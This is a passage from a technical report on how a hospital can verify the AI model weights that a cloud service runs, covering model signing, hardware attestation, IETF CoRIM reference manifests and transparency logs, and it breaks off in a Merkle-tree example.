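Exact matching is inconvenient when names change. Some publishers start the signing workflow from a new tag (a label for one version of the code) at each release, so the account name contains that tag instead of the branch. A policy author might write a pattern instead of an exact name. In these examples, `*` stands for any text.

| Pattern | What the author wanted | What else it accepts |
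| --- | --- | --- |
| `*@ibm.com` | IBM's model team | Any other IBM address |
| `https://github.com/example-publisher*` | The publisher's repositories | Those of `example-publisher-free`, a name a stranger could register |
| `https://github.com/example-publisher/*` | The release workflow | Every workflow in every repository of the publisher, including experiments |
| `.../sign-release.yml@*`, after the full repository address | The release workflow, on any tag | A branch on which one employee changed the script without review |

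The missing slash in the second row is easy to overlook, and it lets in outsiders. The other patterns mostly let in the publisher's own staff. That is still a risk, because an intruder would need to take over only one of many accounts or repositories, perhaps one that nobody has maintained for years.

If the hospital has to allow for tags, it can fix everything up to the `@` and require `refs/tags/` after it. That excludes branches, but the hospital then depends on the publisher to restrict who may create tags.

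### The hospital's rule

In the hospital's case, the publisher signs from one branch, so an exact match is enough. *S* now contains a single pair:

- **Account:** `https://github.com/example-publisher/clinical-summariser/.github/workflows/sign-release.yml@refs/heads/main`
- **Issuer:** `https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com`

The verifier accepts the weights if *B* passes and an OMS signature over a statement whose root hash is *d* meets the four keyless conditions for this pair. The publisher has confirmed that no other repository can call the signing file.

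M1, M2 and M3 all pass, and so will M4 if the same workflow signs it. The publisher's chat model does not pass, because another repository builds and signs it. The repository's name serves as the missing product label, as long as the publisher uses this workflow only for the summariser. If the publisher renames the repository or the file, the hospital must edit its policy, as it would for a new key.

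### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. It writes that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. In the security documentation for its enterprise software, however, NVIDIA writes that it has started signing and aims for complete coverage eventually.

NVIDIA signs models with a certificate rather than keylessly. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users download this certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would save the certificate once and keep using that copy. *Model Signature Verification* uses Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, as its worked example. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA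 published those files, but the user has to trust that NVIDIA received them intact from Meta.

NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so if an insider altered a model between training and signing, the altered version would get a valid signature. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible for this reason, and to sign again at publication.

IBM signs Granite models keylessly but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. HiddenLayer, whose staff help lead the OMS project, says that Kaggle, Google's model and dataset site, is "actively adopting" OMS, which does not necessarily mean that Kaggle's models are signed. Hugging Face, where many publishers release open models, had no built-in signing feature in late 2025, ralphbean notes, although talks with the company were on the project's roadmap. Publishers can still upload a signature file there with the model.

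OpenSSF would like hubs to sign each model at upload, in the name of the uploader's account, and to display a "signed" status. This would probably spread signatures much faster than waiting for every publisher to set up its own signing. But the hub would then both confirm the account and make the signature, so an intruder at the hub could alter a model and sign it in the publisher's name. If the publisher signs before uploading, then signing does completely remove the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering the model, as CoSAI argues. The hospital should therefore prefer the publisher's own workflow as the signer, even if its hub offers signatures.

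There seems to be no study of how often users verify any of these signatures, and current tools do little to encourage it. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, but users have to verify the signature themselves. To do this, they have to find out which version the software runs, download the model, the signature and the certificate, and run the verification command.

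Often no signature covers what people run. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that many users of local models run compressed copies that third parties made from the signed weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* adds that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release, including its templates and configuration files.

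## Where is the signature checked, and how does the verifier learn who signed?

The hospital's rule requires a valid signature by the publisher's release workflow, but the evidence described so far contains only the digest *d*. Someone has to obtain `model.sig`, check it and connect the result with *d*. The attested machine can do this before it loads the weights, the hospital's verifier can do it when the evidence arrives, or a separate service can do it in advance and give the verifier a list of digests.

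All three arrangements accept M3 when everyone is honest. They differ in how much software the hospital has to trust, what its records show afterwards, and how quickly it can reverse a decision about a signer.

### The machine checks the signature

Before the service loads M3, a checking program inside the protected virtual machine verifies the files against `model.sig` and applies the four keyless conditions. The machine then adds the outcome to its claims document. The entry can include the signer's identity or only the fact that the check passed.

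Some evidence formats already have a field for the signer. The RFC Editor's *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* specifies such a format for devices with Arm chips. Each software component in the token has a hash and a signer ID, which is typically the hash of the signer's public key. A verifier may accept any firmware from a known signer ID without checking for a particular version. The IETF draft *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) puts both a digest and a signer ID into the reference values for each component in Arm's confidential computing design.

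The measured-component format, which takes Arm's token as its model, has the optional "authorities" list. An entry for M3 might look like this, with placeholders for the two encoded values:

```
{
  "id": ["clinical-summariser", ["3.0"]],
  "digested-measurement": ["sha-256", "DIGEST_OF_M3"],
  "authorities": ["PUBLISHER_ID"]
}
```

An authority is normally a public key or a hash of one. That doesn't suit keyless signing, where the publisher uses a new key each time. But Frost and colleagues also allow any identifier that belongs uniquely to the signer, so a hash of the account name and issuer would work. The parties must define what the identifier means in a profile, a document that specifies how they use the format. A verifier that doesn't know the profile must reject evidence that contains the field. The list can also hold several signers, such as a publisher and an outside auditor.

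Neither format includes the component's signature. The verifier receives a signer's name and has to trust that something on the machine verified that signer's signature.

### Why the measurement must cover the checker and its settings

A cloud company that wants to run altered weights could attack this check in three ways:

- It could replace the checking program with one that reports "signed by the publisher" for any file.
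- It could leave the program alone and replace the trusted root certificate. The program recognises Fulcio by a root certificate stored on the machine. The company could create its own certificate authority, install that root instead, and issue itself a certificate that names the publisher's workflow. With a forged log to match, the genuine program would accept the forged signature.
- It could add an account of its own to the signer list and sign the altered weights with it. The program would then work exactly as designed and report a pass.

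If the machine names the signer, the hospital can at least notice an unfamiliar account in the last case. A bare "pass" hides it.

The measurement must therefore cover the program, its roots and its signer list (if the machine applies one). It is simplest to put them all in the boot image. The settings can also stay in a separate file whose hash goes into the evidence at launch. AMD's report has a field for this, HOST_DATA, which the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) fills in. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the container runtime Kata puts the hash of its own policy there. Because the cloud company controls the hypervisor, the value is useful only if the verifier compares it with the hash of the settings the hospital approved. Measured software inside the virtual machine must also refuse a settings file with any other hash.

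Measuring a policy file's address is weaker than measuring its contents. A Red Hat planning ticket for signed container images proposes fixing two values in the virtual machine's image: a switch that turns on signature checks and the address of the policy file. The launch measurement then covers the address, but somebody could still change the file stored there. This is safe if only the data's owner can supply that file. In *Signed Images*, documentation for the open-source project Confidential Containers, the user gives the signature policy to a key broker service. The policy specifies the signed image and the location of the public key. If the cloud company could redirect the machine to its own broker, the machine would enforce the company's policy.

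### A correct check of the wrong files

Sigstore's model-validation operator performs OMS checks on clusters that run Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. An operator is a Kubernetes program that manages other programs. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), this one adds a container to each workload with a certain label, and the container checks the signature on the model's files before the model server starts.

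After any one-time check at startup, another container that shares the storage could change the weights, and the check doesn't run again if only the model server restarts. Kliukovkin mentions that the model-validation operator has a prototype mode that keeps rechecking the files. For attestation, it is better for the loader to hash the bytes as it loads them and for the signature check to use that same *d*.

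The model-validation operator has no mode for pinning a digest. It decides locally whether a workload may start, and the hospital would learn of that decision only if the attestation evidence also covered it. Whoever controls the cluster can remove the label. Kliukovkin has proposed building OMS checks and digest pinning into KServe, a platform for serving models, but the proposal also assumes that the cluster's control software is trustworthy. Trusting that software makes sense for a company that wants to protect its own cluster from tampered downloads, but the hospital wants protection from the company that runs the cluster.

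The same work shows that hashing a large model during the download adds much less time than hashing it afterwards. Downloading a 140 GB test file took about 37 minutes. Hashing it during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while a separate pass afterwards brought the total to about 57 minutes. A signature checker that rereads files the loader has already hashed would add a similar delay.

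### When the hardware or hypervisor reports the signer

The hypervisor, rather than software inside the virtual machine, can make the claim about the signer. Amazon's hypervisor produces the evidence for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, which it calls PCRs. PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 are hashes of the image file, the kernel and the application. PCR8 measures the certificate that the developer used to sign the image. The verifier therefore receives both the exact digest and the signer's identity, and its policy can test either.

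PCR8 identifies one certificate, whereas SGX's MRSIGNER identifies a key. If the developer renews the certificate for the same key, the certificate's contents change, which changes PCR8, and the hospital has to edit its policy. Renewals could be frequent, because an enclave image with an expired certificate won't start and AWS's sample command sets a certificate lifetime of 20 days. A policy that requires a particular PCR8 value also excludes enclaves in debug mode, because their PCRs are all zeros.

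AMD's SEV-SNP has an optional identity block. Asad and colleagues describe its use:

1. The owner of the virtual machine computes the expected launch measurement.
2. The owner puts it into the identity block, together with the launch settings, identifiers for the image and a security version number, and signs the block with an ID key.
3. The hypervisor passes the block, the signature and the public key to the chip's security processor.
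4. The security processor checks the signature and compares the block with what it measured. If anything differs, the virtual machine never runs.
5. Every later attestation report contains a digest of the ID key, next to the launch measurement.

As with SGX, the verifier must compare the ID key's digest with an allow-list. The report can also contain the digest of a second key, the author key, which signs the ID key. A policy that matches the author key therefore keeps working when the owner replaces the ID key. The programming library *sev 8.0.0*, on docs.rs, takes both keys when it builds the block's authentication data.

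A key digest in the report can identify a launch measurement instead of a signer. Edgeless Systems wanted its product Contrast to use the launch check without asking customers to trust the company as a signer. Contrast fixes the signature at σ = (2, 1) and computes a public key *pk* for which Verify(*pk*, block, σ) = 1. Nobody knows the matching secret key. A different block gives a different *pk*, so the key digest identifies one launch measurement with one set of launch settings, and checking it is in effect digest pinning.

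Nitro and SEV-SNP report only the signer of an image, but a developer can make that signature cover the weights by writing *d*₃ into the measured boot image and making the loader refuse weights that don't match it. M4 then needs a new image and signature, but the ID key stays the same, so a policy that tests only that key needs no change. The holder of the ID key has to approve every combination of software and model, so the hospital must trust that holder to check the publisher's signature first.

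### The verifier checks the signature

In this arrangement, the machine reports only *d*₃. The verifier doesn't need the weights, only the short signature file `model.sig`, which it gets either from the service along with the evidence or from wherever the publisher keeps its releases. It computes the root hash of the signed file list, compares it with *d*₃, and applies the four keyless conditions using its own copy of Fulcio's root and its own *S*.

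The verifier doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the signature. A forged signature fails the check, and a missing one leads to refusal.

In Google's Confidential Space, software in the virtual machine looks for signatures on the running container image and sends them to Google's verifier, which checks them and lists the valid ones in its attestation result. Google's tutorial explains that each signature must include its own public key. A stranger's valid signature can therefore appear in the list too, so the data owner's policy has to check for a particular key.

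According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the relying party receives the image's digest and, for each signature, the key's fingerprint, the signature and the algorithm. But the tags that Google adds for access policies on Amazon's cloud contain either the digest or the key fingerprints, never both in one token, so a policy there can't use the tags to require both an approved signer and an exact digest.

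The hospital couldn't use this feature for M3 as it stands. It covers container images, so M3's weights would have to be part of one. It also doesn't support keyless signatures, so the policy couldn't name the publisher's workflow.

A match on the signer doesn't replace the checks in *B* either. The security firm NCC Group (2025) warned that an access policy for Amazon's cloud might omit the test for "STABLE", a claim about the Confidential Space system image. A workload running on a debug image could then obtain access. The container's signature would still be valid, because it doesn't cover the system image.

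### Protecting the verifier from what it checks

A verifier that checks signatures has to parse files from untrusted sources. A flaw in the parsing code could affect every service that relies on the verifier, while the same flaw on one attested machine affects only that machine.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for attestation evidence. It extends Trustee, an open-source verifier from the Confidential Containers project. Trustee has 11 modules for different kinds of evidence, some of which use large C and C++ libraries with a history of serious flaws. With TrustMee, the attester instead names a WebAssembly component, a small program that can check its evidence. The verifier runs the component in a sandbox, where it can't reach the verifier's signing key. For AMD's evidence, this added less than 3 milliseconds when the host machine accelerated the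 cryptography.

The verifier now has to decide whether to trust a component that the attester chose, much like the hospital's decision about weights. Before running the component, the verifier computes its hash and checks its signature, if it has one. The signed attestation result always contains the hash, along with the signer's public key if the component was signed. A policy can pin the hash or accept any component from a listed signer. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that pinning prevents a return to an older component. Accepting the signer lets that signer choose the versions, so the verifier must also enforce expiry dates and revocation.

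They also require the verifier to choose its policy independently of anything the component claims. Otherwise, a malicious component could choose the rules for its own approval, for example by claiming that it had checked evidence from an Intel TDX machine so that the verifier would apply the TDX policy.

The hospital could make the same mistake with models. Suppose it has a strict policy for patient records and a loose one for a chatbot about visiting hours. If the verifier selected the policy by the model's reported name, the cloud company could label any weights "visitor chatbot" and pass under the loose policy. The key service should select the policy by the key that the machine requests, so that a request for the records key always leads to the strict policy.

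### A service checks signatures in advance

The hospital can also finish the signature check before any machine requests a key. When the publisher releases M3, a reference value service at the hospital downloads `model.sig`, applies the four keyless conditions and adds *d*₃ to the list *D*. When evidence arrives, the verifier only tests whether *d* ∈ *D*. The cloud company never handles the signature, and the verifier needs no code to parse model signatures.

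In Trustee, the Reference Value Provider Service supplies expected values, and the Attestation Service compares evidence with them. A hospital could write a program that checks each new `model.sig` and then adds the digest to the reference values.

This may also be the easier way to use model signatures with Trustee. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues explain that a Trustee policy receives only the claims that the module for that kind of evidence has extracted. To test a model's signer during attestation, the hospital would have to extend a module to check the signature and output the signer. If the module already outputs *d*, the hospital only has to add a list entry to accept M3 through the reference value service.

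This is still a signer rule if the service automatically adds everything the publisher signs, even though the verifier compares digests. The service would add M4 to the list the next time it ran. The rule becomes digest pinning only if someone at the hospital approves each entry.

An outside organisation could run the service for many hospitals. A hash in the evidence doesn't show what it stands for. To address this, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara's *Proving Attributes about Confidential Compute Services with Validation and Endorsement Services* proposes services that check a property behind the hash, such as which source code a program came from. The services then sign an endorsement and store it for later lookups. For M3, such a service could endorse the statement that the publisher's workflow signed *d*₃.

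These services would run in protected hardware, so the hospital could attest them as well, but someone would then have to vouch for their measurements. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara end the chain at a root service, whose operator publishes its expected measurements and a certificate from its build process. The hospital would still need a reason to trust the root's operator and code. The two researchers left building and evaluating this design for later work.

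### Forged claims, audits and policy changes

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the AI service after startup and takes over the virtual machine. The launch measurement is still correct, but the attacker can write any claims document and have the hardware sign its hash.

| | The machine checks | The verifier checks | A service checks in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code the hospital must trust, besides the loader and the verifier's basic checks | The checker on the machine, with its roots and signer list | The verifier's signature code | The service and its stored list |
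| What the attacker can claim | Any digest and any signer | Any digest the publisher has signed | Any digest on the list |
| Exact digest available for an audit | Only if the machine reports it | Yes | Yes |
| When a change of signers takes effect | After a new launch, if the machine reports only a pass | At the next request | When the verifier has the updated list |

The attacker can get the records key in all three cases by reporting *d*₃ while running other weights. Checking the signature elsewhere does not prevent this, but it does remove the signature code from the machine, and that code could have contained the flaw that let the attacker in. The attacker can't change PCR8 or the ID key's digest, because software inside the virtual machine doesn't write those fields.

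The digest matters for audits because the publisher will later withdraw M2. If the hospital's records contain only "signed by the publisher", its staff can't find out whether M2 processed patient data in the previous month. With *d* in each record, they can look it up. A machine that checks the signature itself should therefore report the digest and the signer, not just that the check passed.

Policy changes are slowest when the signer list is inside the boot image and the machine reports only that the signature check passed. To remove a signer, the software's developer has to build a new image, the hospital has to approve its measurement, and the cloud company has to restart the service. The hospital can stop releasing keys immediately by rejecting the old image, but this also blocks services running M3 until the new image is ready. If the machine reports who signed, the verifier can apply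 the hospital's current list at the next request.

A verifier that checks signatures itself can also apply a new list at the next request, if nobody relies on an older result. In Confidential Space, the virtual machine fetches its default token once an hour. The data owner's access policy applies whenever the workload presents the token, but the token's list of signatures may be up to an hour old.

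With advance checks, a removed digest can remain acceptable until the verifier next fetches the list, which could take up to 15 minutes if it fetches the list every 15 minutes. To remove a signer, the service also has to delete every digest it accepted because of that signer, so it should store the signer's identity with each digest.

The hospital runs its own verifier, so it has little reason to have the machine check the signature. If the hospital will accept every release from the publisher's workflow, the verifier should check `model.sig` and record both *d* and the signer. If its staff want to test each model first, the advance service is better because they can hold back a digest until testing is done.

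## How do IETF reference value manifests record who vouches for a model?

The hospital needs its own code to connect the publisher's signature with the digest in the evidence, whether its verifier checks `model.sig` itself or relies on a service that checks it in advance. The publisher's other customers would have to write the same code. With a common format, the publisher could instead issue a signed manifest of its models' digests that any verifier could read.

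*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a format for reference value manifests. Its examples describe hardware and firmware, but the format also allows measurements of files, so it can hold a digest of model weights. The latest revision, draft 12, appeared on 1 November 2026 and is in working group last call, the final round of comments before the group asks the IETF's leadership to approve the standard.

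A verifier that uses CoRIM records each claim about a machine together with the claim's authority, the party that asserts it. A key usually represents that party. If the publisher's key is the authority for the claim "these weights have digest *d*₃", the hospital's policy can check for that key.

### What a manifest contains

A CoRIM must have an identifier and at least one tag. It can also list the organisations involved, point to related manifests, and name a profile that adapts the format to one kind of device. A verifier that doesn't recognise the profile has to reject the whole manifest.

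Most of the content is in module tags (CoMIDs). Each contains statements about one or more parts of a machine, which CoRIM calls environments. The statements are known as triples, and every verifier must support these three types:

| Triple | What it contains | Example for the summariser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference value | An environment and its expected measurements | The weights can have digest *d*₃ |
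| Endorsed value | An environment and extra claims about it | The summariser has passed a drug-dose test |
| Conditional endorsement | Conditions on measurements, and extra claims that apply if they hold | If the weights have digest *d*₃, the summariser has passed a drug-dose test |

An auditor who has tested only M3 should use the conditional form. The plain endorsed value would also apply to M4, because it depends on the environment and not on the digest.

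The publisher needs a separate reference triple for each version it wants verifiers to accept. A triple's digest field can hold several digests, but they must come from different hash functions applied to the same object. If the publisher put the SHA-256 digests *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ into one field, every comparison would fail and the verifier would reject all three models.

### Who signs the manifest

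The publisher signs the manifest with COSE, a standard for signing compact binary data. The signed header names the signer in an issuer claim, `iss`. Anyone can write the publisher's name there and sign with their own key, so the verifier has to rely on the signer's certificate, which must lead back to a root the verifier already trusts, called a trust anchor.

Draft 12 requires a manifest's creator to sign it and also lets other parties sign the same content. The verifier must check the creator's signature, and its policy can require it to check others. The hospital could therefore test M3 and then add its own signature to the publisher's manifest.

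A manifest for M3 might look like this invented, simplified example. A real manifest is binary, with small integers in place of most field names.

```
header:
  iss: "publisher.example"
  certificates: PUBLISHER_CERTIFICATE_CHAIN

payload:
  id: "publisher.example/manifests/summariser-3.0"
  tags:
    module tag "publisher.example/summariser-3.0":
      reference triple:
        environment:
          vendor: "publisher.example"
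          model: "clinical-summariser"
        measurement "weights":
          version: "3.0"
          digests: [["sha-256", DIGEST_OF_M3]]

signature: PUBLISHER_SIGNATURE
```

The signature covers the vendor and model names as well as the digest, so the manifest provides the signed product label that a signer rule needs. OMS signatures still lacked such a label in late 2025.

### How the verifier appraises M3

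Birkholz and colleagues divide the appraisal into four phases:

1. **Validation.** The verifier checks the signatures on the evidence and the manifests, discards anything that fails or has expired, and converts the rest into a common internal form. It accepts no further input after this.
2. **Evidence.** It starts a set of records about the machine. The machine's own claims go in first, with the machine's attestation key as their authority.
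3. **Reference values.** It compares each reference value with the evidence. If they match, it adds a second record of the matching claims, with the manifest signer as the authority.
4. **Endorsements.** It adds an endorser's extra claims wherever their conditions hold, with the endorser as the authority.

Suppose the service has loaded M3 and an auditor has signed a conditional endorsement for it. After phase 4, the verifier's set contains three records.

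| Added in | Claims about the summariser | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 2 | Version 3.0, digest *d*₃ | The machine's attestation key |
| Phase 3 | Version 3.0, digest *d*₃ | The publisher's manifest key |
| Phase 4 | Passed the drug-dose test | The auditor's key |

The first two rows contain the same claims, but the publisher vouches for only the second. The verifier then applies the hospital's appraisal policy to the whole set to determine what to accept.

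If the cloud company had loaded altered weights, phase 3 would have added nothing. The matching procedure doesn't treat this as an error, and the altered digest stays in the set with the machine's authority. The policy therefore has to require a record from phase 3, because checking only that the set contains some digest for the summariser would allow any weights.

### Authority as an acceptance rule

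Let *K* be the set of keys whose authority the hospital requires, and let *A* be the set of keys recorded as a claim's authority. The hospital's policy can then be:

Accept if *B* passes and phase 3 added a record for the summariser that contains the digest *d* and whose authority *A* includes every key in *K*.

The hospital can express both acceptance rules this way.

| *K* | Resulting rule |
| --- | --- |
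| The publisher's key | Signer allow-list: accepts every digest in the publisher's manifests |
| The hospital's own key | Digest pinning: accepts only digests that the hospital has put in a manifest |
| Both keys | Accepts only digests in manifests that both have signed |

In the last case, both parties have to sign the same manifest. If each signed its own, the verifier would create two records with different authorities and would not merge them. The policy would then have to check for two records instead of one.

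When the publisher issues a manifest for M4, a policy that requires only the publisher's key accepts M4 without being edited. The verifier only needs to receive the manifest before the appraisal starts.

The policy must require a specific key, not just any trusted signer. The hospital's verifier also has trust anchors for the makers of its processors, whose manifests describe firmware, and the matching rules don't tie an environment to a particular signer. Someone who stole a chip maker's manifest key could therefore list altered weights under the summariser's name, and phase 3 would add a record with the chip maker's authority. The hospital's policy would reject that record because it lacks the publisher's key.

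A reference value without a digest is also dangerous. If the publisher issued one that contained only the version, "3.0", it would match any weights that the machine reported as version 3.0. Under draft 12's phase 3 processing rule, the verifier then copies the whole list of measured elements from the evidence into the new record. Read literally, the rule includes the digest, so the verifier would attach the publisher's authority to weights the publisher had never seen. Elsewhere, the draft describes copying only the claims that matched, which would avoid the problem. Until a later revision settles this, the hospital's verifier should discard any reference value for weights that has no digest.

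### Authority as a condition

A manifest can also contain the authority test. A measurement can have an `authorized-by` field, which lists keys. In a triple used to find matching claims, this field is meant to limit matches to claims with that authority.

The auditor could use it to cover all three file formats of M3 with one endorsement. Listing the three digests would also work, but the auditor could instead require that the version is "3.0" and that the publisher's key is the authority for that claim. The version in the evidence is only a label that the machine reports, but in the phase 3 record the publisher has confirmed that the label belongs to that digest. If the cloud company labelled altered weights "3.0", no such record would exist, and the auditor's claim would not apply.

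The publisher doesn't need `authorized-by` in its own reference values, because the authority there comes from the manifest's signature.

When `authorized-by` lists several keys, every key must match. During a key change, a CoRIM condition that lists both the old and new keys therefore fails unless the claim has both authorities, whereas Azure Attestation accepts either key. The comparison is also byte by byte, so if the verifier records the publisher's authority as a certificate and the auditor's condition contains the bare public key, the two don't match, even though they belong to the same signer.

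The choice of format also determines whether renewing a certificate requires a policy change. The worked example in draft 12 identifies the manufacturer and the certifier who sign the manifests by thumbprints (digests) of their certificates. If the publisher were identified this way, renewing its certificate would change the thumbprint, and the hospital would have to edit its policy, as with AWS's PCR8. A thumbprint of the public key stays the same as long as the publisher keeps the key.

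Draft 12 leaves some doubt about whether verifiers will enforce `authorized-by` at all:

- The pseudocode for conditional endorsements doesn't copy the field into the condition that the verifier tests. The pseudocode for a related triple, which handles a series of conditions, does copy it.
- A note marked "TBC" asks the editors to check where authority comparisons apply.
- An editorial comment in the worked example questions whether endorsements should be matched against reference values in the first place. If the editors removed that step, the auditor's condition could never hold, because the publisher's authority appears only in the phase 3 record.

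A verifier that followed the pseudocode exactly would attach the auditor's claim to any weights labeled "3.0". The hospital is safer if its own policy checks that the digest carries the publisher's authority. Altered weights then fail that check even if the verifier attaches the auditor's claim to them.

### Does authority work with keyless signing?

The hospital's rule so far names an account and an issuer, because the publisher signs keylessly. CoRIM has no standard way to write that pair as an authority. An authority can be a public key, a certificate, a certificate chain, a thumbprint of one of these, or a byte string that identifies a key.

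A keyless signer uses a new key and certificate each time, so naming either as the authority would identify only one manifest. The hospital would have to add an authority at every release and would again be maintaining a list. If it named Fulcio's root certificate instead, it would accept manifests from anyone who can log in to a supported service.

Certificate expiry is also a problem. The signer's certificate must have a valid path to a trust anchor, but Fulcio's certificates last 10 minutes, and Draft 12 doesn't explain how to check whether a certificate was valid when the manifest was signed. A verifier that applied ordinary certificate checks during appraisal would reject the manifest soon after the publisher issued it.

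The publisher can already avoid both problems under draft 12 by signing its weights keylessly and its manifests with a long-lived key. But someone who stole the key could list malicious weights in a manifest, the kind of risk that led CoSAI to prefer keyless signing.

Alternatively, the hospital could hold the long-lived key. Its advance service would check `model.sig` against the four keyless conditions, then issue a CoRIM for *d*₃ signed with the hospital's key. The hospital's service would then be the authority on the digest, so it would have to add the account and issuer as an extra claim to keep the publisher's name in the records.

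CoRIM compares authorities by their keys and ignores the issuer claim, `iss`. If the account name were stored in `iss`, the verifier would need an additional rule to compare it with the account in Fulcio's certificate. The login service would have to be recorded elsewhere, since `iss` holds one value and the policy needs both.

A profile could solve this more neatly. Birkholz and colleagues let profiles add new types of authority, so a profile could define a type that contains an account and its issuer. It might not need a new type, because the draft doesn't prescribe how to construct the byte string that identifies a key. The profile could define that string as a hash of the account and issuer. The verifier would check the four keyless conditions, compute the hash and record it as the authority, and `authorized-by` could use the same value. But every verifier would have to implement the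 profile.

Draft 12 doesn't specify how to record a keyless signer as an authority, though one provision comes close. A CoRIM can arrive without its own signature, inside another signed document or over a secure channel. The verifier then takes the authority from the sender's credential. If CoRIM doesn't support that type of credential, as with a login token, the verifier should create a local authority in a supported format. This provision seems to cover an unsigned CoRIM inside a keylessly signed envelope. The hospital's verifier could then create its own identifier for the publisher's workflow, but an auditor couldn't use that identifier in a condition without knowing how the hospital had created it.

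For now, the hospital's simplest option is to sign its own manifests, since this doesn't depend on the publisher or on a future profile. But a hospital with one verifier and one publisher gains little from this, because a plain list of digests would work just as well. CoRIM becomes more useful when many customers read the same manifest, or when a policy has to combine claims from a publisher, an auditor and several hardware makers.

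### How far CoRIM is used

Veraison, a Linux Foundation project, has written CoRIM libraries in Go and Rust, a command-line tool for creating and signing manifests, and a library that carries out the appraisal. Birkholz and colleagues list the software as alpha quality. It implements draft 06, from October 2024, which is six revisions behind the current draft.

The history page for the IETF's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (2026) shows that the last call began in October 2025. In an assessment on the same page, written two months earlier, Michael Richardson, who is guiding the draft through the process, called the format necessary and well designed, but also "quite complex/tedious". Almost everyone who had implemented it had also helped write the draft, and he thought another implementation would help. Independent programmers are more likely to notice where the text is ambiguous,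 which matters because the format has unresolved questions about authority.

In *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*, Fioccola (2026) asked for a section on how organisations would deploy and manage CoRIM, including any backward compatibility problems. Draft 12 still has no such section.

Some hardware makers already use parts of the format. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes reference values in module tags for each software and firmware release of its attested systems. These values cover only the boot measurements that are the same on every machine. The page is from the documentation for network hardware, not AI models.

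*A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) requires a digest and a signer ID for every firmware component. The signer ID identifies whoever signed the firmware, while CoRIM's authority identifies whoever signed the manifest, and the two may be different companies. Evidence must match both the digest and the signer ID, so a reference value in this profile can't be used to accept every firmware release from one signer. Requiring the digest also prevents a manifest from vouching for a digest it doesn't contain. The profile forbids `authorized-by` in these reference values.

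There seems to be no CoRIM profile for model weights. One would have to define:

- how to name a model, since the comparison treats "clinical-summariser" and "Clinical Summariser" as different environments
- which files the digest covers, and how to combine their hashes
- how to convert the loader's claims into CoRIM's internal form
- how to represent a keyless signer, if the profile allows one.

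Without such a profile, the hospital and the publisher would have to agree on these details themselves, because two parties could both follow draft 12 correctly and still produce values that never match.

Recent individual drafts on AI attestation mostly cover evidence rather than reference values. Messous proposes a claim for a model's hash. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes a signed receipt that ties a model's identity to hashes of one request's input and output. A verifier would still need another source for the model hashes it should expect.

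### A separate proposal for AI models

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed statements about models without using CoRIM. Its five types of record cover the training data, the weights, any compressed copy of the weights, the deployment on a server, and each answer the model gives. Each record refers to the one before it, usually by its hash, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data.

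The publisher signs the record for the weights, which contains the model's name, its version and a hash. Consumers fetch the publisher's public keys from a fixed path on its website, so the signer identity is in effect a web domain. Sharif proposes one signing key for each family of models, which would let the hospital accept the publisher's summarisers without accepting its chat models.

The hash covers the model's arrays of numbers, not its files. Copies in different file formats could share one hash if they stored the same numbers in the same way, and the hospital would need fewer list entries. But the hash leaves out the tokenizer and configuration files, so it wouldn't equal *d*. Sharif also doesn't define the "canonical order" in which to hash the arrays, so two programs might use different orders.

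The record for a compressed copy addresses the gap that Liu and Tsai described, where users run copies that no publisher has signed. It contains the hashes of the original and the copy, and the error that compression introduced in each layer. Unusually large errors might reveal tampering. However, the hospital would have to either trust that the record's signer measured the errors honestly or repeat the measurement with both sets of weights.

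For the hospital, the weakest part is the deployment record. It includes a hardware attestation report, but Sharif's verification steps don't include checking it. Someone who followed the steps would be trusting the signer of the deployment record to have loaded the right weights. Comparing the weight hash with a list of known versions is optional, so the default is to accept weights by signer identity.

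The proposal has no formal standing in the IETF. It is an individual draft by one author, its "Standards Track" label reflects only the author's intention, and it expired on 2 October 2026. The IETF's *References from draft-sharif-ai-model-lifecycle-attestation* lists no documents on CoRIM, COSE or the IETF's attestation architecture. A verifier built for CoRIM would need separate code to read these records and separate rules for mapping their signers to authorities.

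## What does checking a transparency log add?

The hospital's keyless conditions use the transparency log only to show that the publisher signed while its certificate was valid. The log is also a public, append-only record, which lets anyone detect entries that were altered, removed or unexpected. Sigstore records signatures in a log called Rekor. If the hospital's verifier refuses any signature that isn't in Rekor, an attacker who signs as the publisher has to leave a public record of the signature.

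### The Merkle tree

Rekor holds too many entries for a verifier to download them at each request. It arranges them in a Merkle tree, which lets the verifier check one entry with a few hashes. The log's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every byte of every entry.

Take a log with four entries, the third of which records the publisher's signature on M3. Nobody can compute SHA-256 comfortably by hand, so this example combines two hashes with a toy function:

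N(*a*, *b*) = (3*a* + 5*b*) mod 97

where "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the entries themselves hash to 12, 45, 7 and 30.

```
              86            root
           /      \
        67          74
       /  \        /  \
     12    45     7    30
     e1    e2    e3    e4
```

- N(12, 45) = 261 mod 97 = 67
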